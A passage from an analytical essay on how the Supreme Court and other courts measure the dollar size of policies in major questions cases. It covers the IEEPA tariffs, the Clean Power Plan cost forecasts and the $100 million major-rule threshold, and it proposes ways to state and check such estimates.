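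Tariffs raise the same problem in a different form. Phillip Swagel, the CBO's director, told an interviewer in April 2026 that the Supreme Court's ruling alone would add $2 trillion to deficits over a decade. New tariffs under other laws would recover $800 billion to $900 billion of that, leaving about $1.1 trillion, as Transport Topics reported in *CBO: Tariff Policy Shifts Could Add $1.1 Trillion to Deficit* (2026). The $2 trillion measures the effect of the tariffs the President imposed under IEEPA, and the $1.1 trillion measures how much IEEPA added to his other powers. Roberts could not have subtracted the new tariffs, which did not yet exist, and there is a good argument against subtracting them at all, since Congress chose to limit the President's power under the other tariff laws.

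### Yearly or total, direct or knock-on

A total means little without its period, because a longer period makes almost any policy look bigger. Yearly amounts are easier to compare with budgets and GDP, but they suit one-time actions badly and depend on the year chosen. The health insurance credits were still relatively small when the Court decided *King*, as Cole and Kennedy of the Tax Foundation wrote in *King v. Burwell* (2015), but forecasters expected them to grow about as large as all other refundable tax credits combined. The Court has used both yearly amounts (the permit offices in *Utility Air*, the credits in *King*) and totals (the loans, the tariffs), and in *Nebraska* it compared a total with one year of federal spending.

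Direct costs are what the affected people pay first. Knock-on effects come afterward, as firms raise prices, cut jobs or put off investment. A judge can check direct costs more easily and is less likely to count them twice. The higher electricity bills in *West Virginia*, for instance, would largely have passed the power companies' compliance costs on to consumers, so adding the two would overstate the total. Tariffs carry the same risk because the importer pays the duty, but according to Rogelberg's *CBO highlights the good news in Trump's lost tariff revenue* (2026), the New York Fed found that Americans in general bore up to 90% of it.

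Knock-on effects may nevertheless be the main reason a policy matters, as with a plan to change how the country generates electricity. They can also partly offset each other. Axios' *Tariffs will lower deficits by $4 trillion over a decade, CBO says* (2025) reports that Swagel expected the tariffs to shrink the economy by discouraging investment, but expected the extra revenue to offset some of this by reducing federal borrowing. The $4 trillion that Roberts relied on includes a knock-on effect he didn't mention, the $700 billion in interest that the government would save by borrowing less.

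### The action or the whole power

In the tariff case, Roberts wrote about the significance of "the authority the President has asserted", which suggests that the relevant sum is the cost of everything the government's reading would allow. But the figures he then gave were for existing tariffs and trade deals. The Court looked more consistently at the whole power claimed in the tobacco case and in *Utility Air*.

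A court has a sound reason to look at the whole power an agency claims, because a court that accepts a reading of a statute accepts it for later uses as well, and the agency's restraint may not outlast the next election. But an unlimited power has no definite dollar cost. The Supreme Court recounted how the President raised one of the duties on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% in less than a week and to 125% the next day, for a total rate of 145% on most of them. Any estimate of the cost of what IEEPA would permit depends on which of these rates one assumes, and for how long. The cost of almost any broadly worded statute would reach into the trillions if a judge imagined its most extreme use.

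The dollar value of a power can be calculated when Congress has limited it. After the ruling, the President imposed a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, in *How Much Will Trump's New 10% (or 15%) Tariffs Raise?* (2026), estimated that the tariff would raise about $35 billion over those 150 days. Even at the maximum rate, a single use of the power would raise only about $50 billion. Without the time limit, the 10% tariff would raise roughly $85 billion a year for as long as the President kept it. It is probably best to put a dollar figure on the action, and on the power only where the statute sets a ceiling. Where there is no ceiling, a judge would make a better argument by saying so than by inventing a number.

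### Dollars or a share

Fifty billion dollars is a smaller part of the economy each year, so comparisons across decades work better as shares of GDP. The phrase "a significant portion of the American economy" seems to refer to a share, but the Court has not calculated one in any case where it used the phrase. It came closest in *Nebraska*, where it compared the program's cost with discretionary spending.

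Measuring a rule's cost as a share of an industry's revenue shows how heavily the rule burdens the people it covers. In *Loper Bright*, fishing companies objected to paying for federal observers on their boats, which Oh Lam's table lists as costing $710 a day and 20% of revenue. The Court did not treat this as a major question, although the burden on the companies was heavy, and the sum was tiny nationally. If a large share of an industry's revenue were enough to trigger the doctrine, it would cover a great many rules for small industries.

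The same sum can also look enormous or modest depending on what it is compared with. The IEEPA tariffs made up 41% of customs duties in 2025, according to Roll Call's *Court ruling puts federal revenue forecast on shaky ground* (2026), but well under 1% of GDP.

### The $4 trillion, step by step

The tariff figure is the largest public estimate in these cases, and it involves nearly every choice described so far. The government's brief said that the IEEPA tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion "in upcoming years".

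Those years run through 2035. The CBO's projection, published on August 22, 2025, consists of $3.3 trillion in lower deficits before interest and $0.7 trillion in interest. Bloomberg Government's *CBO Slashes US Budget Tariff-Savings Estimate by $1 Trillion* (2025) counts the years from 2025 to 2035 as eleven. The $4 trillion total averages $364 billion a year over eleven years, or $400 billion a year over ten.

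The projection also covers more than the IEEPA tariffs. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump is bringing in enough revenue from tariffs to cut deficits* that it includes higher duties on automobiles and steel. The President had imposed those duties under a different law, so the brief credited IEEPA with money that would have kept coming in after the government lost. When the CBO lowered its projection for all the tariffs to $3 trillion in November, the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's New Projections Show $1 Trillion Less in Tariff Savings* estimated that about $0.9 trillion of that would survive a ruling against the IEEPA tariffs. By that rough count, IEEPA accounted for about 70% of the money.

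In March 2026, two weeks after the decision, the CBO estimated that ending the IEEPA tariffs would add $2 trillion to deficits from 2026 to 2036, or $1.6 trillion before interest, Rogelberg reported. Over those eleven years, the smaller figure averages about $145 billion a year. That is a little over a third of the $400 billion a year that results from dividing the brief's $4 trillion by ten.

### Four cases on a common basis

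The table compares the tariffs with the tax credits, the eviction ban and the loan cancellation. It uses GDP of about $18.3 trillion in 2015, $23.7 trillion in 2021 and $26 trillion in 2022. Consumer prices in 2025 were about 36% higher than in 2015, 19% higher than in 2021 and 10% higher than in 2022. The tariff figures are based on assumed inflation of 2% a year because the tariffs lie mostly in the future.

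| Measure | Amount | Yearly amount | In 2025 dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credits (*King*) | $20 billion a year, assumed | $20 billion | $27 billion | 0.1% |
| Eviction ban, by rental aid | Nearly $50 billion, all counted in 2021 | $50 billion, once | $59 billion | 0.2% |
| Loan cancellation, present value | $400 billion | $400 billion, once | $440 billion | 1.5% |
| Loan cancellation, lost repayments | 0.08% of GDP a year, 2023–2032 | $21 billion | $23 billion | 0.08% |
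| All 2025 tariffs, with interest | $4 trillion, 2025–2035 | $364 billion | $330 billion | About 1% |
| IEEPA tariffs only, without interest | $1.6 trillion, 2026–2036 | $145 billion | $130 billion | About 0.4% |

Roberts gave no amount for the tax credits, so the table uses the least that Scalia's "tens of billions" could mean and treats it as a yearly sum, which gives only an order of magnitude. The loans appear twice because, under budget law, the government records the entire cost in the year it changes the loan terms, but the Congressional Budget Office expected the Treasury to lose the repayments gradually, over roughly 30 years. The table scales the tariff shares from an estimate in the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Could Reach 131% of GDP Under an Alternative Scenario*, which equated $1.9 trillion through 2036 with 0.5% of GDP.

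The figure for the loans depends heavily on the method. As a lump sum, they come to 1.5% of GDP, the largest share in the table. The same policy comes to 0.08% when counted as lost repayments, which is less than the tax credits.

Roberts wrote that the tariffs "dwarf" the loans, and he was right that they are larger. Discounted at 4% a year, the IEEPA tariffs have a present value of about $1.3 trillion, three times that of the loans. In yearly cash, they are nearly six times as large. Comparing one year of tariffs, at $400 billion, with the entire $430 billion in cancelled debt makes the tariffs look slightly smaller, but that comparison is unfair to Roberts. Still, "dwarf" suits the ninefold gap between the figures he cited better than it suits a threefold gap, and even the threefold gap assumes that the President, who kept changing the tariffs, would have left them in place for eleven years.

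The other definite ratio, in *Nebraska*, also shrinks. Roberts called the loan plan ten times as significant as the eviction ban, but on this basis it is about seven times as large, if one accepts rental aid as the measure of the ban.

### Why rental aid is a poor stand-in

A proxy stands in for a number that can't be found, and it works if the two rise and fall together. Rental aid fails this test as a proxy for landlords' losses. If Congress had appropriated $100 billion instead of $50 billion, the proxy would have doubled, but landlords would have lost less because more of them would have received their rent. If Congress had appropriated nothing, the proxy would have been zero when landlords' losses were highest.

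A rough ceiling on the actual loss can be calculated from the Court's statement that between 6 million and 17 million tenants were at risk of eviction. If each owed $1,000 a month, paid nothing during the two months of the order, received no aid and never repaid the debt, landlords would have lost between $12 billion and $34 billion in rent. The $1,000 is only an assumption, and the total omits damage to property and the loss of control over it. But the other assumptions all exaggerate the loss, and the total is still less than $50 billion.

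The majority might answer that the CDC had extended its earlier ban and could have extended this one. At the upper end of the range, a third month would bring the total past $50 billion. That defense is reasonable, but it measures the cost of the power the agency claimed rather than the cost of the order before the Court, and the majority did not say which of the two the aid was meant to represent. It could have given a range and stated its assumptions in a paragraph, and even the low end would have been a large sum.

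### Stating a sum so that others can check it

Two people who start from the same policy should arrive at the same figure if the person stating it does the following.

1. Say whether the sum is for the action taken or for everything the claimed power would permit.
2. Name the kind of money, who pays it and who receives it. Keep compliance costs, transfers and lost output on separate lines.
3. Say what the estimate assumes would happen without the action, and whether it subtracts benefits or replacements.
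4. Give the first and last year, the total and the yearly average. For a one-time action, give the present value and the discount rate.
5. State which year's prices the sum uses, and divide it by the GDP of the same years.
6. List knock-on effects, including interest, separately from direct ones.
7. Name whoever made the estimate, and the date.

The IEEPA tariffs would have moved about $1.6 trillion to the Treasury between 2026 and 2036, mostly from American importers and their customers. That is about $145 billion a year in nominal dollars, or 0.4% of GDP. The CBO's March 2026 estimate assumes no refunds and no replacement tariffs, and it excludes $400 billion in interest.

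## Checking whether the estimate can be trusted

Courts usually judge a dollar amount before anyone has spent the money, so the figure is a forecast, often supplied by a party to the case. The Clean Power Plan is an unusually good example of how such a forecast can go wrong, because leaked memos show how the justices used one in 2016, and data since then show what the power sector did without the plan.

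### Roberts's $480 billion

The EPA published the final plan in October 2015, and 27 states, along with companies, unions and trade groups, challenged it. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the plan while it heard the case. The challengers then asked the Supreme Court, which had never blocked a federal rule that a lower court was still reviewing. On February 9, 2016, the Court blocked the plan, five to four, in a one-paragraph order that gave no reasons. The New York Times published the justices' memos from the preceding days in *Read the Supreme Court’s Shadow Papers* (2026).

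Roberts gave no cost figure in his first memo. He argued that the EPA's reading of the statute was new and that power companies were already changing their plans because of it. Breyer suggested waiting, since no company had to do anything until 2022. Roberts then wrote that people had described the plan as the most expensive regulation ever imposed on the power sector, with net costs estimated "as high as $480 billion from 2017-2031 (in present value)". In a footnote he cited two consultants' studies and conceded that their figures were "likely at the high end of a possible cost range".

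Sotomayor called this a "likely biased view". She cited the EPA's estimate of $1 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and $5.1 billion to $8.4 billion in 2030, which the agency considered comparable to the cost of its other power plant rules. Kagan thought the Court was badly placed to settle disputed facts at that stage. Kennedy, whose vote appears to have decided the matter, wrote three sentences and did not mention a dollar amount, so it is hard to know whether the $480 billion changed the outcome.

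No court had yet tested any of these numbers. In *Chief Justice Roberts and the Clean Power Plan*, Steve Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, objects that Roberts took his facts from the challengers' applications and from outside sources such as a BBC interview. Vladeck also notes that Roberts had doubts about where the cost studies came from.

### What the figure measured

The $480 billion estimate came from a study by NERA Economic Consulting. Seven industry groups, representing coal, oil refining, railroads and mining among others, commissioned the study. The New Republic's *Chief Justice John Roberts Sounds a Lot Like the Fossil Fuel Lobby* reported that two coal companies seeking the suspension belonged to one of those groups.

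*Potential Energy Impacts of the EPA Proposed Clean Power Plan* (Harrison, Smith and colleagues, 2014) used a model of the whole economy that represents more than 17,000 generating units and calculates the cheapest way to meet the limits. In both main runs, each state met its own target. In the first, states could use all four methods the EPA had in mind: more efficient coal plants, more use of existing gas plants, more renewable and nuclear power, and programs to reduce electricity demand. The extra energy spending came to $366 billion. In the second, states could use only the first two methods, because some lawyers doubted that the EPA could count the others, and the extra spending came to $479 billion, the number that Roberts rounded up.

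The study also concerned the proposed rule of June 2014. Roberts acknowledged this and considered the final rule similar in magnitude. But the final rule expressly let states count renewable power and reduced demand, which the scenario behind his figure excluded.

The industry figure of $480 billion is at least 57 times the EPA's $5 billion to $8 billion, but much of that gap comes from comparing a fifteen-year total with the cost of a single year. Harrison and colleagues put the yearly cost for 2029 to 2031 at $94 billion in the restricted scenario, about 11 to 18 times the EPA's figure for 2030, and at $33 billion in the other, about 4 to 6 times the EPA's figure. The disagreement was still large, but a good part of it concerned what states would be allowed to do.

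Eleven weeks before Roberts wrote, Smith (2015), in *Written Testimony of Anne E. Smith, Ph.D*, gave a House committee a newer estimate by NERA, for the final rule. NERA projected that energy spending would rise by $220 billion to $292 billion in present value from 2022 to 2033. Some of that increase was the price of emission permits, which is a transfer because the money would go back to households. Excluding such transfers, consumers would lose $64 billion to $79 billion, at most about a sixth of the number in Roberts's memo.

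Smith also criticized the EPA's accounting. The agency had reported a cost of $1.4 billion for 2020, but according to Smith its own files showed $17.4 billion of spending in that year. The EPA had spread the cost of demand-reduction programs over 21 years, which is a legitimate way to state a cost but hides when the money is spent. Smith calculated that the EPA's projected spending from 2022 to 2030 had a present value of about $76 billion.

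The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported the plan, also criticized NERA's work. NRDC's *New Study, Same Old . . . Tricks* accused the firm of comparing cumulative costs with the EPA's annualized ones and of wrongly counting the permits, and both sides were partly right.

| Estimate | Version of the rule | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues, two methods allowed | Proposed | 2017–2031 | $479 billion, present value |
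| Harrison and colleagues, four methods allowed | Proposed | 2017–2031 | $366 billion, present value |
| Smith, energy spending including permits | Final | 2022–2033 | $220–292 billion, present value |
| Smith, net loss to consumers | Final | 2022–2033 | $64–79 billion, present value |
| EPA's projected spending, as Smith recalculated it | Final | 2022–2030 | About $76 billion, present value |
| EPA, as published | Final | 2030 only | $5.1–8.4 billion |

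The estimates use prices from different years between 2011 and 2015, which makes little difference here. The close match between Smith's net figure and the recalculated EPA figure is partly coincidence, since they cover different years and kinds of cost. Even so, the estimates from the coal industry's consultants and the EPA were much closer in late 2015 than the justices' memos suggest.

### The target met without the plan

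The plan never took effect, but the power industry still met the plan's 2030 emissions target in 2019, according to David Doniger in *New York Times Shadow Docket Papers Show Flimsy Foundations*. Doniger is not a neutral source, because he is a senior attorney at the Natural Resources Defense Council and represented it in the case.

The Trump administration, which opposed the plan, gave a similar account. EPA's *Repeal of the Clean Power Plan* (2019) reported that market trends had put most states on track to meet their targets and that there was likely to be "no difference" between a future with the plan and one without it. EPA announced at the time that it expected power-sector emissions to fall as much as 35% below their 2005 level once its replacement rule was in force, compared with the plan's goal of about 32%. Little of that drop would come from the replacement, which EPA projected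 would cut emissions by less than 1%, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency repealing a rule has a reason to argue that the repeal will make little difference, but here both sides of the dispute reached much the same conclusion.

The forecasters' main mistake was in the baseline, their picture of the future without the plan. NERA's baseline had coal-fired generation rising by 11% between 2017 and 2029, an assumption that came from the federal Energy Information Administration's 2014 projections, not from the industry. But gas and renewable power became cheaper than coal, and the market produced emission cuts that NERA had expected only from the plan.

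The EPA's later estimates show how much a result can depend on the baseline. When the agency proposed to repeal the Clean Power Plan, it expected net savings of $51.6 billion, according to American Action Forum's *Understanding Why the EPA’s Clean Power Plan Replacement Is Regulatory*. Repeal and replacement together were expected to save nearly $60 billion. American Action Forum's *Why the Trump Administration’s Replacement for the Clean Power Plan* (2019) explains that the final analysis, which accounted for the decline in emissions already under way, instead projected a cost of nearly $1 billion.

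Some of this was visible in 2016. Sotomayor quoted the EPA's view that the plan was consistent with current trends in electricity generation. *Supreme Court's Stay of Clean Power Plan Fails an Economic Test*, written by economists in Resources, concluded that harm to the coal sector could not justify the Court's order, because the market was already moving quickly away from coal and states had a lot of flexibility over timing.

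### Did a false forecast make it a minor question?

Doniger argues that both of the Supreme Court's Clean Power Plan decisions rest on a "stunningly false factual premise". He writes that meeting the target actually cost nothing, so the plan had no economic consequences and could not have posed a major question. He also says that the 2022 decision mentions "billions" only in Gorsuch's concurrence, but this is wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court (2022) repeated the government's own projection of billions in compliance costs.

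His claim about cost is mostly right. If the industry would have met the target anyway, the plan itself would have added little. But "zero" is too strong. The EPA found that most states were on track, but the others would have had to cut emissions further or buy credits from elsewhere. States would also have spent money writing and enforcing their plans. The plan would also have made the target legally binding. If gas prices had risen sharply, which nobody in 2016 could rule out, the plan would have been expensive because it would have kept power companies from going back to coal.

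The inference that a question is minor because the cost is low is much weaker. The EPA claimed a lasting power to shift generation away from coal, and cheap gas made only one use of that power inexpensive. A ruling on what a statute allows has to be somewhat abstract, though Doniger complains that Roberts framed the question in 2022 as an abstraction by asking whether the EPA could restructure the energy market.

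Kevin Bromberg, who reviewed EPA rules for about forty years at the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, replied to Doniger on the same Yale law blog, Notice & Comment. In *Response to David Doniger Regarding the Supreme Court*, he objects that Doniger wrote only about cost and ignored whether the EPA had the authority to issue the plan. He recalls that the agency was more concerned with a rule's political appeal and effectiveness than with its legal durability. He thinks the majority in 2016 was telling agencies that they could not put a doubtful rule beyond review by getting industry to comply before the courts could act.

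The memos support him on this last point. In June 2015 the Court had ruled against the EPA's limits on mercury from power plants, and the next day the agency announced that most plants were already complying or close to it. Roberts cited the episode in both memos. Alito warned that unless the Court acted, its eventual opinion would be "a mere postscript", a phrase Bromberg attributes to Roberts.

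Bromberg doesn't defend the $480 billion figure. He agrees with Vladeck that the Court relied improperly on facts outside the record and misapplied the standard for emergency relief. His reply is therefore stronger for 2022 than for 2016. In 2022 the Court was deciding what the statute allowed. A bad forecast could remove one sign of a major question, but the EPA's claim would still be novel and broad. In 2016 the challengers also had to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm, so the size and timing of the costs mattered a great deal. The EPA treated the two issues separately when it repealed the plan. It expected the plan to make no difference but still concluded that the plan exceeded the agency's authority.

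### Who gains from a high figure

Challengers benefit from high estimates, which help show both harm and economic significance, while an agency defending a rule usually benefits from low ones. A judge can therefore treat the agency's own forecast as a rough minimum, as the 2022 opinion did with the "billions". Similarly, Alito argued in 2016 that the EPA could not rely on its model to justify the plan and then disown it as too uncertain when the challengers cited it. The model showed 5.1% less coal capacity in 2016 with the plan than without it. The government answered that the model used simplified assumptions, was not designed for such short-term predictions, and would overstate early effects. It added that no challenger had named a real plant in immediate danger of closing. It is fair to expect an agency to be consistent, but a model that is adequate for forecasting 2030 can still be poor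 at forecasting the next year.

An agency's incentives can also reverse. An agency that wants to repeal a rule gains from a high estimate of the rule's cost, as with the $51.6 billion in promised savings. In the tariff case, the government emphasized trillions of dollars to show the Court how much would be lost if the tariffs were struck down. But even a forecaster with no stake in the result can be far off. The government's $4 trillion figure came from the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office, which soon had to lower it.

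A study can make reasonable assumptions even when its sponsor has a stake in the result. NERA's clients supplied their own, more pessimistic estimate of how much coal plants could improve their efficiency, but it changed the estimated cost by less than 1% in the scenario that allowed all four methods. NERA also assumed that the first round of demand-reduction programs would cost about $900 per megawatt-hour saved, well above the EPA's $550. The EPA raised its own figure to $1,100 for the final rule, although it also assumed that further savings would become cheaper. NERA published both of its main scenarios, and the most misleading step was quoting the higher one without its conditions.

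### How regulatory forecasts usually turn out

One rule can't show whether cost forecasts are generally too high. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared estimates made before 28 rules took effect with later findings. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

For EPA and workplace safety rules, however, forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. The totals were too high largely because forecasters misjudged how much change the rules would produce, either because they had the wrong baseline or because firms did not fully comply. Forecasts of unit costs were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives such as tradable permits, partly because firms found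 cheaper methods than expected.

The Clean Power Plan fits both findings, since it allowed trading and its forecasters had the wrong baseline. But 28 rules is a small sample, and it includes only rules that someone later studied. The sample gives a judge reason to suspect that a forecast of total cost is too high, but no way to estimate by how much.

### Four checks

A reader without an economic model can still test a figure in a court opinion or a brief.

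1. Check the period. Convert every estimate to the same years before comparing them, and make sure that each one describes the current version of the policy.
2. Check the source. Find out who paid for the estimate and who chose its assumptions, then look for a figure from someone with the opposite interest.
3. Check the baseline. See what the forecaster expected to happen without the policy, and compare the first few years with what has happened since.
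4. Check the range. Find the other scenarios in the same study, and then other studies. By May 2015 there were at least six of the proposed Clean Power Plan, which Hopkins (2015), in *Modeling EPA’s Clean Power Plan*, compared. If the sum would look large even at the lowest credible estimate, the dispute over its exact size hardly matters. If it looks large only at the top, the argument depends on the forecast, and a judge should say why that forecast deserves belief.

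## Comparing the sum with a fixed dollar line

Even with a reliable estimate, a court must still decide whether the sum is large enough to count toward a major question. The simplest test would be a fixed amount, and federal regulators have used one to classify rules for more than forty years. They call a rule "major" if its annual effect on the economy is $100 million or more. Despite the similar name, a major rule need not raise a major question. Agencies issue dozens of major rules a year, and the label brings extra analysis and delay but doesn't cast doubt on their authority.

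### What the $100 million line triggers

The $100 million figure predates the order that made it famous. In the 1970s the White House required agencies to study how their major proposals would affect inflation, and at first let each agency decide which proposals were major. The Council on Wage and Price Stability eventually suggested a threshold of $100 million in costs in one year or $150 million over two years, according to *White House Orders, Bulletins, and Memoranda on Regulation*.

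President Ronald Reagan gave the figure its lasting form in Executive Order 12291 (1981), which defined a rule as major if it was likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. A rule below that amount still qualified if it was likely to cause a major increase in costs or prices, or significant harm to competition, employment or investment. For each major rule, the agency had to write an analysis of costs, benefits and cheaper alternatives, and usually had to send it to the White House budget office 60 days before proposing the rule. For other rules, the office needed only ten days' notice.

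The order also included a requirement that closely resembles the major questions doctrine. Before approving a final major rule, the agency had to determine that the rule was "clearly within the authority delegated by law" and publish a legal memorandum defending that conclusion. A dollar amount could therefore trigger a demand for clear authority four decades before *West Virginia*. But the agency judged its own authority, and the order gave nobody a right to enforce the requirement in court.

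President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which kept the $100 million threshold. Congress then wrote the figure into two statutes, the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act and the Congressional Review Act.

| Source | What it counts | What crossing the line triggers | Line now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12291 (1981) | Annual effect on the economy | Impact analysis, early White House review, legal memorandum | Replaced in 1993 |
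| Executive Order 12866 (1993) | Annual effect on the economy | White House review and a full assessment of costs and benefits | $100 million |
| Unfunded Mandates Reform Act (1995) | Spending in any one year by state, local and tribal governments together, or by the private sector | Written statement of costs and benefits, and a search for less burdensome alternatives | $100 million, adjusted for inflation to about $187 million in 2025 |
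| Congressional Review Act (1996) | Annual effect on the economy | A 60-day wait before the rule takes effect, and a report to Congress within 15 days | $100 million |

The Congressional Review Act requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, to report on whether the agency issuing a major rule followed the required procedures, not whether the rule is wise. The 60-day wait before such a rule takes effect gives Congress time to reject it before companies spend money to comply. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that 119 of the 462 major rules issued under President Biden had effective dates that were too early, with no valid claim to an exception.

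### Where the line stands now

In April 2023 President Biden raised the threshold in Executive Order 12866 to $200 million and told the White House's regulatory review office to adjust it every three years for growth in GDP. President Trump revoked the change on January 20, 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094*, so the threshold is $100 million again. Crews (2026) notes in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* that the Congressional Review Act's threshold did not change. During the 21 months when the higher threshold applied, a rule with an annual effect of $150 million could be major under the statute but fall below the threshold in the executive order.

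Inflation has made the $100 million line much stricter, because it now covers rules with smaller real effects. Consumer prices in 2025 were about three and a half times as high as in 1981, so Reagan's $100 million would be about $350 million today. Biden's increase roughly made up for inflation since Clinton's order, because prices slightly more than doubled between 1993 and 2023.

The line has fallen even further behind GDP, which grew from about $3.2 trillion in 1981 to nearly $31 trillion in 2025. A line that kept the same share of GDP would now be about $950 million.

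### How many rules it would catch

GAO counted 93 major rules in the first year of Biden's term, 83 in the second, 101 in the third and 185 in the last, when agencies hurry to finish rules before a new President takes office. Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, used GAO's database to calculate yearly averages of 62 under George W. Bush, 84 under Obama, 86 in Trump's first term and 116 under Biden. The count for 2025 was 79, though late reports will probably raise it.

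Those four presidencies produced nearly 2,000 major rules in 24 years, or about 82 a year. The eight Supreme Court decisions that supply most of the evidence on dollar amounts came about once every three years. O'Connor wrote in the tobacco case that courts might hesitate in "extraordinary cases", and major rules, issued every four or five days, are too common to count as extraordinary.

Many of the rules are routine. Crews lists 40 economically significant actions that agencies had recently completed in spring 2025, including new patent fees, efficiency standards for walk-in coolers, the annual deductible for part of Medicare, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fee schedule. The Department of Health and Human Services issued 105 of the 462 major rules that GAO studied. Some of its longest rules set Medicare payments by a statutory deadline, and Congress clearly wanted the department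 to set them. Crews notes that major rules can also reduce burdens.

The "major rule" category also excludes some of the most important decisions because it covers only agency rules. Trump imposed the IEEPA tariffs through executive orders, so they would not have counted as a "major rule" even though they involved the largest sums ever to come before the Court in a major questions case.

### The REINS Act

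For years, Republicans in Congress have wanted to give the $100 million line more legal effect. The REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would prevent a major rule from taking effect unless Congress approved it within 70 legislative days. At present, a rule takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it and either the President signs the resolution or Congress overrides a veto. Congress has overturned 42 rules that way since 1996, according to GAO.

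Supporters of the REINS Act argue that Congress has delegated too much and supervised too little. The bill's statement of purpose, in the Congressional Record (2023), predicts that required votes would lead to more carefully drafted laws and make legislators accountable for them. Just Security's *Why the REINS Act's Approach to Regulatory Reform Is So Problematic* and other critiques describe the bill as a way to obstruct regulation. The counts of major rules support this criticism on one practical point, since Congress would have had to approve between three and four rules a week in the last year of Biden's term, including Medicare payment rules that its own statutes require by a set date.

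The REINS Act is not law. Members have introduced it in every Congress since 2009, and it regularly passes the House under Republican majorities but has never advanced in the Senate, according to National Taxpayers Union's *Who Signs Off on Major Rules*. The House passed it by 221 votes to 210 in June 2023. In February 2025 the Senate voted 53 to 47 for a budget amendment that set up a reserve fund for the bill but did not enact it, as Axios' *GOP faces tough road for rule-busting REINS Act* (2025) reported. Supporters then tried to attach it to that year's large budget law and failed after a fight over Senate procedure. A budget bill appeals to supporters because it needs only 51 votes in the Senate, whereas the REINS Act by itself would need 60 to overcome a filibuster, as E&E News' *GOP renews deregulation push despite megalaw loss* explains. On May 5, 2026, National Consumer Law Center's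 *Letter Opposing REINS in Reconciliation* (2026) urged congressional leaders to keep the act out of another budget bill.

A separate House bill from January 2026, H.R. 6971, would also require Congress to approve major executive orders. That would close the gap that let the tariffs through, but the bill has not moved past committee.

How high a dollar line should be depends on what happens to the rules that cross it. A line of $100 million is reasonable for requiring an economic analysis, because an unnecessary analysis wastes only some staff time, but it is far too low for requiring a vote of Congress or for having courts presume that the agency lacks the power. In *What's the Difference*, Crews proposed a more graduated system, with separate tiers for rules that cost $50 million to $100 million, $100 million to $150 million, and so on. He wanted to make the categories clearer, but tiers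 could also carry different consequences.

### Trying higher lines against the Court's cases

If $100 million is too low, a higher figure might separate major questions from ordinary ones. The table compares three candidate figures with the sums in the six cases that have a usable one. The sums are yearly, except where the policy was a single event and a one-time sum is given. The coal figure is the EPA's estimate for 2030, and the tariff figure is the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the IEEPA duties alone.

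| Case | Sum tested | $1 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion | Did the Court expect clear authorization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Utility Air* | Over $22 billion a year in administrative costs | Over | Over | Under | Yes, as one of two reasons |
| *King* | $20 billion a year, assumed | Over | Over | Under | No, it only withheld deference |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* | $46.5 billion, once | Over | Over | Under | Yes, as a fallback |
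| *West Virginia* | $5.1–8.4 billion a year | Over | Under | Under | Yes |
| *Nebraska* | $400 billion once, or $21 billion a year | Over | Over | Over or under | Yes |
| *Learning Resources* | $145 billion a year | Over | Over | Over | Yes, for three justices |

A fixed line of $50 billion does not fit these cases. Only the tariffs clearly exceed it. The eviction case, at $46.5 billion, falls just short, and the student loans are far over the line if counted as a lump sum but well under it if counted as lost repayments.

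A line of $10 billion does better but excludes *West Virginia*, the case that gave the doctrine its name. Counting the trillion dollars of lost output instead of the compliance costs would include the case, but the result would then depend on the choice of measure rather than on the line. The line also puts *King* on the same side as the student loan case, although the Court treated the two very differently.

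A line of $1 billion a year includes all six, but it would also include ordinary decisions, since a routine update to Medicare's hospital payments can change spending by more than $1 billion. No dollar line can account for *Gonzales v. Oregon*, the assisted suicide case, in which little money was at stake.

Appeals courts have considered smaller sums. In 2021 Biden ordered federal contractors to pay their workers at least $15 an hour, which the Labor Department expected to transfer about $1.7 billion a year from employers to workers. The Tenth Circuit let the order stand in *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (2024), and so did the Fifth Circuit in *Texas v. Trump* (2025), but the Ninth Circuit ruled against it in *Nebraska v. Su* (2024). The three courts reviewed the same policy and the same sum, but disagreed about how much power the President has under a statute on economical and efficient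 government purchasing. The dispute lost most of its practical importance when Trump revoked the order in March 2025, as PolicyRisk's *President Cancels More Harmful Prior Executive Actions* notes.

The wage order would exceed a line of $1 billion a year but not one of $10 billion a year. Over ten years, though, the transfers would total about $17 billion. If a $10 billion line did not state its period, judges could reach either answer.

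In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), the Fifth Circuit considered a rule on how much salaried workers must earn before employers can stop paying them overtime. The rule's economic impact was about $472 million, more than four times the major rule threshold. The court found this too small compared with the much larger sums in the Supreme Court's cases and declined to apply the doctrine. The decisions give very little guidance on amounts between $472 million and the EPA's figure of about $5 billion for the coal plan.

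### For and against a number

In his 2017 dissent in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC*, Kavanaugh listed four factors: the money involved, the effect on the overall economy, the number of people affected, and attention from Congress and the public. Oh Lam regards the last factor as more political than economic. Kavanaugh conceded that the Supreme Court "has not articulated a bright-line test", and he offered none himself. He called the financial impact of the Federal Communications Commission's "net neutrality" rule, which restricted how internet providers could treat the traffic they carry, "staggering" but gave no amount. In 2024 the Sixth Circuit also thought that net neutrality was likely a major question.

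His list gives judges factors to consider but no threshold for meeting them, and no rule for when they conflict. The contractor wage order, for instance, involved moderate sums and a few hundred thousand workers but drew a lot of public attention.

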